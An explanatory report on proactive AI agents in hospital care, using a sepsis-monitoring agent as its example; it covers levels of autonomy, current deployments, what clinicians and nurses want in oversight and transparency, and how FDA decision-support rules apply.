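# Trust, accountability and transparency requirements for proactive AI agents in clinical settings

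## What a proactive clinical agent is and what it can do

A proactive clinical agent is an AI system that monitors patient data and decides whether and when to speak or act, without a request from a user. Most medical software responds only when a doctor opens a record or types a question. A proactive agent runs in the background of a ward or clinic and reads new results as they arrive. It can interrupt a nurse, prepare an order or, if the hospital allows it, carry one out.

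Hospitals have long used software that issues rule-based alerts without being asked, such as when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact or a potassium result falls outside the normal range. Newer agents use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which can read free-text notes as well as numbers and can operate other software. An agent that detects a problem can therefore also order the test. Before a hospital installs one, it has to decide what staff need in order to rely on it, how to reconstruct what it did, and who is accountable if a patient is harmed. The answers will be very different for an agent that messages a nurse than for one that gives a patient an intravenous drug.

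### Proactivity and autonomy

*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) distinguishes proactivity from autonomy in agents that write software, and the distinction also applies to medicine. Proactivity is deciding whether and when to act without a prompt. Autonomy is the extent to which an agent's actions take effect without a person approving them. An agent can have either property without the other, though writers on AI agents often conflate them.

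Bayesian Health's sepsis monitor is proactive but has almost no autonomy. It reads the patient's presenting complaint in the emergency department, laboratory measurements, vital signs, procedures and medications, according to Healthcare Dive's report on a summary by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Without being asked, it puts a flag such as "sepsis risk high" into the record, and a clinician has to decide what to do about it. The FDA cleared the product on 30 April 2026 (FDA, 2026). The agency's definition of this device type, reproduced in Innolitics' *Software Device To Aid In The Prediction Or Diagnosis Of Sepsis*, allows alarms but rules out using the software as the sole determining factor in assessing whether a patient has sepsis.

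*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a pilot, announced by the state in January 2026, in which an AI agent from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for consumers who request it. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression. The agent is not proactive, because it starts work when a patient asks, but it is planned to renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one.

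It is not clear that Doctronic's prescription refill pilot in Utah has reached autonomous operation. Physicians review the system's output for the first 250 patients, and they were still checking it after five months of results, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with those recommendations 91% of the time. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the pilot is better evidence of what an autonomous but not proactive agent would look like than of how well one works.

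Agents also differ in how proactive they are. Bui and Evangelopoulos distinguish reactive agents, which run only when someone starts an exchange, from scheduled agents, which run at set times or on predefined triggers. Their third type, the situation-aware agent, watches a continuous stream of events, weighs the benefit of speaking against the disruption it would cause, and adjusts to feedback. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey covering many fields, adds a test based on who made the decision to act. A timer that the user set in advance goes off without a prompt, but the user has already decided when it should. By that test, the old potassium alert is not proactive. A learned sepsis flag is harder to classify because its model evaluates a changing record, but people may have fixed the alarm threshold beforehand.

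### The four choices, on a ward

Tang and colleagues give an agent that may speak unasked four choices at each decision point: silent, ask, assist and act. A silent agent does nothing visible but keeps watching, and its next observations may settle the matter. When it asks, it seeks a missing fact, a preference or permission. When it assists, it offers something the person can turn down, such as information or a draft. When it acts, it uses tools, commits resources or changes something in the world. They write each decision as a triple (*m*, *z*, *ℓ*), where *m* is one of the four choices, *z* is the content (the particular question, draft or order) and *ℓ* is how the agent delivers it, including the channel and any explanation. Autonomy depends on *m* and the scope of *z*, not on *ℓ*, so an order is no less autonomous if the agent delivers it with a quiet notification.

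Sepsis shows how much these choices can differ. It is the body's overwhelming reaction to an infection, and it can damage tissue, shut down organs and kill. At least 1.7 million US adults develop it each year and at least 350,000 of them die during their hospital stay, according to *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, a news brief from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre. The early signs, including fever and a fast heart rate, are common in other conditions, but each hour of delayed treatment can reduce survival by 8%. Doctors commonly measure lactate, a substance that can build up in the blood when tissue runs short of oxygen, and give intravenous fluids to support blood pressure. In a dialysis patient, who passes little or no urine, the extra fluid can collect in the lungs and make breathing difficult.

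An agent on a general ward might read vital signs, laboratory results and notes. If a patient's heart rate climbs overnight, her temperature reaches 38.6°C, and a nurse notes redness around a catheter, the agent has five options.

| What the agent does | Choice | What takes effect without approval | Cost if the agent is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | Silent | Nothing | A patient with sepsis loses time |
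| Messages the nurse | Ask or assist | An interruption | The nurse loses a few minutes |
| Drafts an order for a lactate test | Assist | Nothing, until a clinician accepts the draft | A clinician rejects the draft, or signs it by mistake |
| Places the lactate order itself | Act | A blood test | An unnecessary needle and some laboratory time |
| Starts intravenous fluids | Act | A treatment | Possible harm, above all to a dialysis patient |

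The agent can use its message to the nurse to ask ("Is she more confused than this afternoon?") or to assist ("Her heart rate has risen for three hours"). Sending the message is also slightly autonomous because nobody approves the interruption, although nothing happens to the patient until the nurse acts.

The draft order is a supervised suggestion because nothing happens until a clinician accepts it. Placing the order and starting the fluids are autonomous actions because they take effect without prior approval, whether or not the agent tells someone afterwards. A nurse may still draw the blood or hang the bag, and could refuse, but a chance to stop the action is a weaker safeguard than a duty to approve it.

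The last two options both count as "act", but a hospital could sensibly allow one and forbid the other. Tang and colleagues address this with separate tiers of permission for reading, drafting, making reversible changes, communicating externally, and making irreversible commitments. Each permission specifies an object, a purpose and a duration. On a ward, the equivalent is the permitted scope, a written list of which actions the agent may take, for which patients and under what conditions. It might let the agent order lactate tests for adults on two wards but not let it order fluids.

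According to the survey, an agent also must not infer permission from behaviour. A nurse's acceptance of the last twenty drafts is evidence of her preferences, but it does not authorise the agent to act on the twenty-first without her approval. The agent's authority can shrink automatically, though. An agent that may order a test can instead write a draft or ask a question when its confidence is low or the risk is high. For example, it might send a message about a dialysis patient when it would order the test for another patient.

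### Six levels of autonomy

The best-known scale of machine autonomy is the one the engineering body SAE uses to grade driving automation from 0 to 5. *BehaviorSFT* (Kim, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adapts it for healthcare agents and introduces BehaviorBench, a test of reactive and proactive behaviour in language models.

| Level | What the agent does | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No automation | Gives no help with any clinical task | Performs every task and makes every decision |
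| 1. Clinician assistance | Displays information and simple rule-based alerts | Makes all decisions, takes all actions and interprets what the system displays |
| 2. Partial automation (reactive support) | Carries out a defined sub-task on request or on a preset trigger, such as summarising recent results | Supplies inputs, monitors the sub-task, steps in when the output is wrong, and remains responsible for the whole |
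| 3. Conditional automation (contextual proactivity) | Volunteers suggestions and makes some decisions within a limited clinical context, such as recommending the next test | Monitors the agent and the clinical situation, ready to take over |
| 4. High automation (proactive decision support) | Makes significant decisions and acts for long periods without oversight, within its defined context | Serves as a fallback for complex or novel cases, and may oversee several AI-managed cases at once |
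| 5. Full automation | Performs all clinical tasks within its scope, under all conditions | Provides high-level oversight or manages the system; the tasks themselves may need no clinician |

The biggest change for staff comes between Levels 3 and 4. At Level 3, a clinician watches the agent and must be ready to step in at any time. At Level 4, the agent may adjust a drug dose within set limits or start a standard protocol, and the clinician handles the exceptions. The term "decision support" understates this role because the agent is now taking actions. Level 3 supervision is harder on a ward than in a car, because a nurse has several patients and cannot watch how the agent handles each one.

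The sepsis agent's level on this scale depends on the action. Recommending a lactate test is Level 3, while placing the order unsupervised or starting fluids under a standard protocol is Level 4. A hospital therefore learns little from a vendor's claim to sell "a Level 3 agent" unless the vendor lists each action the agent can take.

The scale also ranks proactivity and autonomy together, with reactive systems below Level 3 and proactive ones from Level 3 up. The two cases above fit it badly. Bayesian's monitor alerts clinicians without being asked, like a Level 3 system, but leaves them nearly as much work as a Level 1 system would. The planned Utah agent would wait for a request, like a Level 2 system, but then act as independently as a Level 4 system.

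Kim and colleagues also use "proactive" more loosely. In one example, a user asks the agent to confirm a medication list, and the chart includes a drug the patient is allergic to. Pointing out the allergy counts as proactive because it goes beyond the question, even though the user started the exchange. An agent could do that well and still be unable to choose when to speak up on a night shift. The scale's makers proposed it as a framework and did not test it in hospitals. It is most useful as a vocabulary for describing the clinician's role.

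### What hospitals run in 2026

Most of the agents in US hospitals do administrative jobs. Early in the year, hospital executives told Becker's Hospital Review that one agent at Intermountain Health, a system of 33 hospitals, had triaged more than 150,000 IT incidents in five months, and that another service there had resolved about 35,000 staff enquiries to human resources. The same executives were cautious about clinical uses. Eric Shelley of Northwestern Medicine said of high-stakes clinical work that "we're still in the first inning". Mass General Brigham had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. HonorHealth in Arizona was using agents for follow-up after discharge and for testing before surgery, but had not yet extended them beyond those departments.

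Newer agents work closer to the patient but take over few decisions. *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (HLTH, July 2026) describes "autonomous" agents at two health systems. Advocate Health's pharmacy agent summarises a patient's history, medications and notes for the pharmacist verifying an order, and other agents automate parts of infusion scheduling and patient messaging. At ECU Health in North Carolina, one agent summarises transfer requests for nurses and another summarises records before discharge-planning rounds. ECU itself reports that the transfer agent saves about 20 hours of chart review a week and has produced no hallucinations since launch.

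Summaries of this kind can still mislead the person who reads them, but a person makes the decision. The word "agent" in a product's name doesn't reliably show that the product is proactive. In September Oracle Health extended its Clinical AI Agent to nurses. TechTarget's *Oracle Health expands Clinical AI Agent to nurses* lists its functions as voice commands, patient summaries and voice charting, none of which involves monitoring a patient and alerting clinicians without being asked.

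Sepsis monitoring is the main exception. Cleveland Clinic, Johns Hopkins, the University of Rochester and MemorialCare all use Bayesian Health's tool, according to MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026). Cleveland Clinic announced an expanded rollout in September 2025 (Cleveland Clinic, 2025). CIDRAP cites a 2022 study of more than 764,000 patient encounters at five hospitals, in which sepsis patients were 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted on the alerts. MemorialCare's James Leo told MedCity News that there is a 3.6% absolute reduction in mortality when staff engage with the alert.

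Both figures depend on whether a clinician responded. Staff may respond faster on a calm shift or to a patient whose case is already clear, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with the software. The figures do show that the tool's value depends on clinicians responding to it.

Language models are also starting to be used in this area. Clinical Trials Arena reports on a trial in two emergency departments at the University of California, San Diego, in which a "sepsis care agent" from Clariyon gave 66 physicians near-real-time feedback on their sepsis care. The agent made recommendations, and the physicians remained in charge of treatment.

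Plans for agents to act more independently are further along in billing. Epic, which has 43.7% of the acute-care market for electronic records, says in *Real Results Right Now* that its billing assistant will eventually complete coding sessions and submit insurance appeals on its own, within limits that each hospital sets. Early adopters already have Agent Factory, the company's tool for building agents without writing code. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) reports that Epic will make the tool widely available in 2027, so hospitals that have so far bought agents from vendors will be able to build their own.

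## What clinicians and nurses ask for

The most direct evidence on what staff want from such agents comes from a German interview study, *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues, 2026). Between November 2025 and February 2026, the researchers interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses from hospitals and outpatient care. Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes and began with a standard briefing so that everyone started from the same definition of agentic AI. The interviewees would hand over some work, but they wanted to know what the agent had changed, what they could do if they disagreed, and which actions it could never take alone.

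### Which tasks staff would hand over

The German interviewees were most open to delegating scheduling, documentation, referrals and discharge arrangements. They worried more about delegating clinical work that involved uncertainty, risk or professional judgement. Their views depended on the consequences of a wrong action, so the same person could accept an agent that books a follow-up appointment and refuse one that changes a treatment.

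Nurses in China set nearly the same limits. *Intention to Use Large Language Models Among Clinical Nurses in China* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 nurses from seven hospitals in Jiangsu and Shanghai, all of whom knew or used chat tools such as DeepSeek and ChatGPT. The nurses liked the tools for records, handover notes and teaching material, but rejected them for assessing a patient's condition, responding to emergencies and making clinical decisions. One intensive-care nurse who trains junior staff wanted a strict ban at any stage involving patient safety or risk assessment. Taken literally, that would rule out even a sepsis agent that only sends messages, because its purpose is to estimate risk.

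Other clinicians would let software flag a problem but not choose the treatment. Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues interviewed 22 physicians, nurses, pharmacists and allied health professionals at eight institutions for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026). One participant was comfortable with AI flagging an abnormal heart tracing but not with AI naming a drug: "Flagging creates a conversation. Prescribing closes it." By that reasoning, an agent could message the ward nurse but not start fluids. The lactate test falls in between, because it is an order but its result gives staff something to discuss.

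Intensive-care nurses in Istanbul were more specific about the control they wanted. In *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement*, Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues (2026) ran seven focus groups with 38 nurses from two hospitals. The groups discussed five scenarios, including one with a persuasive but misleading AI recommendation. The nurses found AI advice useful only if they could question, verify, delay or override it. An override is a clinician's rejection, reversal or stopping of what the agent proposed or did. The option to delay is easy to leave out of a design. One nurse described a system drawing her attention to a minor problem while her patient's circulation was failing. She might agree with the advice but need to deal with it twenty minutes later, which a screen with only "accept" and "reject" buttons doesn't allow.

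Only one of these studies compared a supervised suggestion with something close to an autonomous action. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 emergency and critical-care staff at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and interviewed 11 clinicians, six of them nurses. The interviewees saw two mock alerts about changing a patient's intravenous fluid. The first had buttons to accept or reject the change. In the second, the system had already ordered the new fluid, and the clinician had to cancel the order to reject the change. Ten of the 11 preferred the first.

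That result is one-sided enough to take seriously, but it comes from 11 people looking at pictures of alerts. The two versions differed in more than one feature, and everyone saw the pairs of alerts in the same order. Several members of the research team are investigators in the clinical trial that the alerts came from, but any resulting bias would more likely favour the software than the clinicians' objections to it.

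The Emory survey also asked whether staff would trust AI for four kinds of patient. For a stable ward patient, 75% said they would, compared with 47% for a deteriorating ward patient and 44% for both a critically ill patient in intensive care and an emergency patient without a diagnosis. Trust was higher for the stable patient than for each of the others by a statistically significant margin, while the differences among the other three were not significant. Darla and colleagues suggest starting with lower-acuity uses, where trust is highest, and extending from there, but they have not tested this plan.

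A sepsis agent mostly monitors stable patients, but it alerts staff when a patient seems to be getting worse, which is when they trust it less. A hospital cannot solve this by choosing an easier ward, but it can start by limiting the agent to less consequential actions, such as sending messages, and leave the orders to people.

Clinicians' openness to AI may depend on whether they need help with a decision, as well as on severity. Five of the Emory interviewees, all physicians or advanced practice providers, worked through a case of septic shock. They were sceptical of AI for the first round of fluids and for choosing antibiotics in an uncomplicated case, but more receptive for later decisions about further fluids, drugs to raise blood pressure and steroids. The early steps follow a protocol that these clinicians already know, so advice adds little. Five people are too few to confirm this,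 but a hospital should probably ask its staff whether they need help with a decision as well as whether they would trust AI to provide it.

### Responsibility stays, and checking replaces doing

Accountability is the duty to answer for an outcome, explain it and bear its consequences. The German interviewees expected to remain fully accountable. A physician told Mache and colleagues that saying "The AI did it, not me" was not an option, and a nurse said that a harmed patient would come to the staff, not to the software. In Istanbul, a nurse said that staff would be at fault if they followed AI advice without questioning it and harmed a patient. These expectations about blame are not statements of law, but they shape how people will behave around an agent.

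Mache and colleagues argue that professionals cannot reasonably take full responsibility for actions they cannot adequately observe, understand, interrupt or reconstruct. This is more useful to a hospital than a general demand for "human oversight" because it names four abilities the hospital can design for. If an agent orders a lactate test at 3 a.m., the nurse must be able to see the order and why the agent placed it, and to cancel it before anyone draws blood. The day team must be able to find out later that no human ordered it.

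When an AI system takes over a task, staff have to monitor, correct and manage the system. Mache and colleagues call this second-order workload. A German nurse said, "The work doesn't really go away. It just shifts." Another nurse expected automatic documentation to free time for patients but would still want to check what the system had entered. If an agent drafted 30 orders in a shift and a nurse needed two minutes to check each one, the checking would take an hour.

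Claims about saved time are therefore hard to interpret unless they subtract the time spent checking the agent's work. ECU Health's figure of 20 hours of chart review saved each week, for example, would fall to 5 if nurses spent 15 hours comparing the agent's summaries with the charts. A proactive agent also adds a mental burden that measures of time don't capture. It keeps running after a nurse has finished her own tasks, and one interviewee expected to keep thinking about what it was doing after work.

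Staff also doubted that they would keep checking the AI's output. "The danger is that people stop questioning the system because it usually works," said a nurse in the German study. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other information shows it is wrong. In the Emory survey, 79% agreed that overreliance on AI poses risks. In Jordan, 17 of 22 interviewees worried about confident-sounding AI errors. A surgeon there said that a junior doctor's mistake can usually be detected, for instance from a gap in the history or an uncertain voice, while a wrong answer from AI may carry no such sign.

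Junior staff have the most to gain from an agent and may be the least able to spot its mistakes. An emergency physician in his second year told Abu Assab and colleagues that AI could be like a "silent supervisor" for someone who constantly second-guesses himself. Senior nurses in China worried that younger colleagues who asked AI first would lose the ability to observe and judge for themselves. Staff want to check the agent's work but also expect to get worse at it, so their willingness to check is no substitute for experiments that count how many errors reviewers catch.

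### What staff want the agent to show them

In the Emory survey, 79% of respondents agreed that understanding how AI produces its outputs increases their trust, while only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. The gap suggests that staff would rather inspect the advice than assume it is sound. The survey does not show that explanations lead people to trust the right outputs, and an explanation can make wrong advice more convincing. Hospitals should therefore aim for calibrated trust, meaning that staff rely on a system as much as its accuracy in similar cases warrants.

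All 57 respondents rated transparency as important or very important. Hardly anyone would call it unimportant, so these ratings are little help to a hospital deciding what to build, and the interviews are more useful. When Darla and colleagues showed interviewees a brief alert and one with a fuller rationale and a link to the research, seven of 11 chose the fuller one. Two others wanted a short message with a link.

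Nurses in the Chinese study by Li and colleagues wanted tools to cite guidelines, textbooks or hospital protocols. But one emergency nurse said that answers delay care if they take dozens of seconds to arrive or come as a long paragraph. A sensible design would give a reason short enough to read while walking to the bed, with the sources one click away.

When an agent takes actions, staff need to know what it does as well as why. A German nurse was happy to let software coordinate the next steps in a patient's care but still wanted to know "what it has done and where things have been changed". Mache and colleagues extend this into what they call operational transparency, which means staff can see what an agent has done, is doing and will do next, as well as why it gave an output. For example, a nurse would see that the agent messaged her at 02:10, drafted a lactate order at 02:12, and will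 contact the doctor at 02:40 if nobody responds. Knowing the next step lets her intervene before it happens. The interviewees also wanted to trace actions later, which requires an audit trail, a time-stamped record that lets staff reconstruct what the agent did.

Clinicians distrusted the data as well as the software. An Istanbul nurse said she would first check whether the numbers on the monitor were right and then reassess the patient. An Emory emergency physician complained that there was "a lot of garbage" in recorded vital signs. A loose sensor can produce an alarming oxygen reading, and a nurse who sees only "sepsis risk high" can't tell that the alert came from that reading and can be dismissed. The agent should show which readings it used and when staff or devices recorded them.

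Good results elsewhere did not satisfy the Jordanian interviewees. A senior cardiologist said that AI needed to be proven "in our patients and in our hospital". An infectious disease specialist noted that antibiotic resistance in Jordan differs from that in the United States, and a pharmacist described a dosing recommendation that did not account for a patient's herbal medicines. A similar problem for the sepsis agent would be a vendor's accuracy figure that does not show how accurate the agent is for dialysis patients.

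Eight of the 11 Emory interviewees preferred an alert that did not mention AI, and some said they were tired of the term. This preference should not become a requirement, since Darla and colleagues acknowledge that removing the label conflicts with transparency. A hospital can drop the marketing language, but it should not hide where a recommendation came from, because a nurse who mistakes the agent's draft for a doctor's will check it differently.

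### Where nurses and physicians differ

Physicians and nurses both want explanations, limits and a way to intervene, but their concerns differ. In the German interviews, physicians talked more about professional accountability for bad outcomes, while nurses talked more about noticing and dealing with a wrong action at the bedside. The Jordanian physicians were also concerned about diagnostic responsibility, clinical autonomy and liability, and nurses there raised hospital approval, bedside workflow and how to escalate a problem. Pharmacists concentrated on doses and drug interactions, which makes them obvious reviewers for any agent that drafts prescriptions.

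They also trust tools for different reasons. The Jordanian cardiologist wanted to see the system work. A senior oncology nurse in the same study said she would trust a tool if the hospital said it was verified and safe, because "I cannot independently evaluate an algorithm." That is reasonable, but it relies heavily on the hospital's approval. If the hospital has only checked that the software connects to the record system, nurses may still take approval to mean that the tool is safe for their patients. Management should tell nurses what the hospital tested and on which patients.

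Nurses may also want a sepsis agent more than doctors do. In the Emory survey, nurses prioritized image interpretation and the prediction of deterioration and sepsis, while intensive-care physicians preferred help with antibiotic selection and images. The survey included only 12 nurses and eight intensivists, so this is weak evidence at most. But it fits the division of work on a ward, where the nurse usually has to notice when a patient's condition has changed.

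The sharpest difference concerns authority. An intensive-care nurse in Jordan described the difficulty of objecting when a doctor gives an order based on AI advice: "Nurses carry risk but not authority." Even a perfect override button would not solve her problem, because by the time the advice reaches her it has become a doctor's order, and she has to challenge a colleague. But one of the Istanbul nurses said that she and her colleagues already question doctors' orders, so they would certainly question AI. Before a hospital counts nurses as a safeguard, it needs to know whether nurses on its own wards can question doctors' orders.

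Adam Hart, a nurse, was told to follow a sepsis protocol for a patient on dialysis. Extra fluid is dangerous for dialysis patients, so a protocol that suits most people with suspected sepsis can injure this patient, and the nurse at the bedside may be the last person able to prevent it. Nurses have to be able to refuse an agent's instructions, even when a person tells them to comply.

Nursing unions want staff who disregard automated advice to be protected from discipline. Adding an override to the software isn't enough, because a nurse who expects a reprimand for refusing the protocol won't feel free to use it. Some of that protection may have to come from law, but a hospital can write its own policy before it switches an agent on.

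Physicians have a similar fear. The Jordanian cardiologist imagined rejecting the AI's advice, seeing the patient have a bad outcome, and being asked why he had not followed it. But if he followed bad advice, he would still be responsible as the professional. An agent makes this worse by recording every disagreement. A log of overrides helps show where the agent goes wrong, but if managers also use it to rate individuals, clinicians will learn to accept the agent's advice even when they disagree.

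Both groups asked for training, but in a different form from what they usually get. Of the 22 Emory respondents who had used AI in their clinical work, 12 named insufficient training as a barrier. Interviewees there preferred hands-on help from experienced colleagues to online courses. A nutritionist in Jordan worried that hospitals would train the doctors and leave out the nurses and allied staff who deal with the system at the bedside. On a ward with a sepsis agent, that would leave the people who receive the alerts untrained.

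### Most respondents were imagining the agent

The main weakness of this evidence is that most respondents were judging agents they had never used. Mache and colleagues describe many of their interviewees' accounts as anticipatory. In Istanbul, 35 of the 38 nurses had never or rarely used AI for problems in intensive care. At Emory, 35 of 57 respondents had not used AI in clinical practice, and the interviewees judged mock alerts. The Chinese nurses had experience with chat tools, which respond only when asked. None of these studies observed nurses and doctors working for months with an agent that places orders.

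People asked about AI agents may have different products in mind. In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people in the United States with first-hand experience of AI systems in healthcare. Most were researchers or developers and only one was a nurse practitioner, so the study is better evidence about the field than about ward staff. It found no shared definition of "agentic AI", and it found that systems sold as autonomous operate under near-total human oversight. A survey respondent who would accept an AI agent may be thinking of a tool that summarises notes. The German briefing reduced this problem by giving everyone the same definition, though it may also have influenced their answers.

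The samples are small and the participants volunteered. Of the 57 respondents at Emory, a single health system, 47% called AI reliable, but the share in a larger group of similar staff could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 60%. The Istanbul nurses were 28 years old on average. Li and colleagues excluded nurses with no knowledge or experience of language models, who might have been the most sceptical.

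Staff in Germany, Jordan and China all talked about responsibility and risk, but their interviewers had asked about both, so the close agreement between countries is not very reassuring. It is also easy to say you want a human in charge when the answer has no consequences. Concrete requests, such as being able to postpone advice during an emergency or see which entries the software changed, deserve more weight because they come from people picturing their own shift.

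The design that staff prefer may also not be the one that protects patients. Clinicians like optional alerts but may miss or postpone them, which Darla and colleagues call the preference-effectiveness paradox. This matters a great deal for sepsis, where the reported benefit of existing software depends on whether someone responds. A draft order awaiting approval does not help the patient if nobody opens it. Hospitals should test what staff ask for, but the results may show that staff need something more intrusive than they wanted.

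### From requests to tests

Evaluations of agents rarely cover these needs. A meta-analysis cited by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues found that 83% of evaluations of agentic AI assessed technical correctness, 30% assessed human-centred factors and only 5% assessed behaviour over time. Part of the difficulty is that every vendor will claim to offer qualities like "transparency", which a buyer cannot check.

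The table turns the requests into requirements for the ward's sepsis agent, each with a test a hospital could run before launch. The studies do not supply pass marks, so the times in the table are starting points that the ward's nurses and doctors should adjust.

| What staff ask for | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits | The permitted scope lists every action the agent may take without approval, and the software blocks all others | In a test record, prompt the agent to order fluids; the order must fail |
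| To know what it changed | Every order, note and message from the agent carries its name and the time | A nurse starting a shift can list everything the agent did for one patient overnight within a minute |
| To know what it will do next | The screen shows the agent's next planned step and when it will happen | Nurses can say whom the agent will contact next, and when, if they do nothing |
| A reason they can use | Each alert gives its main reason in one or two lines, with sources one click away | After ten seconds with an alert, nurses can state why the agent sent it |
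| To check the data | Each alert shows the readings behind it and their times | Insert a false oxygen reading; nurses can find it from the alert |
| To stop it | A nurse can stop the action in one step, without a doctor's permission | On a ward computer, a nurse stops a pending lactate order, and the agent does not place it again |
| To delay it | A nurse can postpone an alert for a set time, after which it returns or goes to a colleague | Postpone an alert during a simulated emergency and confirm that it comes back |
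| Support when they disagree | A nurse who objects to an action can reach a named senior clinician, and the action waits meanwhile | Simulate a dialysis patient and a colleague who insists on fluids; time how long a decision takes |
| No punishment for overriding | Written policy protects good-faith overrides and keeps the override log out of individual appraisals | Staff representatives review the policy and check who has opened the log |
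| Manageable checking | The hospital sets a maximum checking time per nurse per shift | Observe several day and night shifts and count the minutes |
| Proof from their own hospital | Staff receive the agent's false-alert and missed-case figures for local patients, with dialysis patients shown separately | Ask nurses and doctors on the ward to find the figures |
| Training for everyone affected | Each person who receives the agent's output first practises on cases where it is wrong | Include planted errors in the practice cases and record who rejects them, by profession |

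## Checking what regulators require

A hospital can negotiate with a vendor over most of what its staff ask for, but both must meet some requirements set by law. In the United States, the most demanding of these come from the FDA and apply only if the agent is a medical device. Federal rules for electronic records and state laws on clinical practice also apply. In the European Union, the same agent is subject to medical device law and, from 2028, the AI Act.

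### When the FDA treats the agent as a device

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from device regulation. The software must meet all four of these conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
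- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

These conditions are law. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which explains how the agency interprets them, is non-binding guidance. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, makes a small correction to one issued on 6 January. The January revision replaced 2022 guidance that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought went further than the statute, according to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington.

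The guidance's examples of devices include software that analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a professional. Messaging the nurse about possible sepsis therefore almost certainly makes the ward agent a device, even if it never places or changes an order.

The agent would probably still be a device if it left out the word "sepsis" and wrote only that the patient's heart rate had risen for three hours. The FDA's examples of devices also include software that analyses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings from the record and alerts staff to signs of deterioration.

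The hourly readings matter because the FDA treats repeated measurements as a pattern, but generally not routine vital signs taken at separate encounters. The agency accepts that there is a continuum between the two, and vital signs recorded every four hours on a ward fall somewhere along it. Whether those readings count as a pattern makes no difference for a sepsis alert, which fails other conditions anyway, but it could decide the regulatory status of a slower tool, such as one that reviews a week of readings before discharge.

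### Independent review and urgent decisions

For software to pass the independent-review test, the FDA recommends that it identify its intended users and patients, list the data it needs, and describe in plain language how its developers built and validated it. The software should also show the patient facts relevant to its recommendation and point out any missing or corrupted values. Nurses made a similar request when they asked to see the readings behind an alert.

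A tool can count as a medical device even when the decision it supports is not urgent. In one FDA example, software trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It is a device because the doctor cannot see which information it considered or which variables influenced the result, and cannot tell whether the software suits her patients.

The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive tasks fails the test, however well it explains its recommendations. It reasons that professionals do not have enough time to review the basis of a recommendation during such tasks, and that automation bias increases under time pressure. The agency counts as errors both following wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt came, so an agent that stays silent is a concern, as is one that raises false alarms.

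Covington points out that the FDA has not defined "time-critical", but the agency's examples give some idea of what it means. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events can avoid FDA enforcement, while the same software predicting an event in the next 24 hours remains a device. A sepsis agent works on a timescale of hours, so it is clearly on the time-critical side.

The setting can determine whether software that recommends intravenous fluids is regulated as a device. According to the FDA, software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and recommends several fluid options can stay outside device regulation, but an agent that flags possible sepsis and recommends giving fluids immediately cannot.

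The draft lactate order is harder to classify. The FDA exempts lists of standard orders for a clinician to choose from, such as tests and treatments for adults with pneumonia symptoms. It also does not intend to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software meets every other condition. But the agent drafts this order in response to signs of possible sepsis, and the decision is urgent, so a hospital should assume that the draft is part of the device.

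Acting autonomously makes the agent less likely to qualify for the exemption, which covers software that supports or provides recommendations. If the agent places an order itself, no one has a recommendation to review before the order takes effect. This is an inference from the statute, since none of the FDA's examples involves software placing an order by itself, but it is hard to read the statute another way.

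The FDA applies these tests to each function separately. An agent might have an unregulated function that summarises notes and a regulated one that detects sepsis, so when a vendor says its product is "FDA-cleared", the buyer needs to know which functions the agency cleared. Bayesian Health's clearance, for instance, rules out relying on the alert alone, so it may not cover use in a hospital that connects the alert to automatic orders.

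The guidance also has no general exception for software a hospital builds for itself. A hospital that makes its own sepsis agent with a tool such as Epic's Agent Factory should get legal advice before assuming device rules apply only to vendors.

### What the FDA has left open

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, including those built on large language models. It proposes judging risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting autonomously, and by how serious the consequences are if the output is wrong. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* gives prescribing medication and initiating a set of clinical orders as the paper's examples of fully autonomous action. By these criteria, an agent's order for a lactate test and its order for a bag of fluids would differ only in how serious the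 consequences of an error would be.

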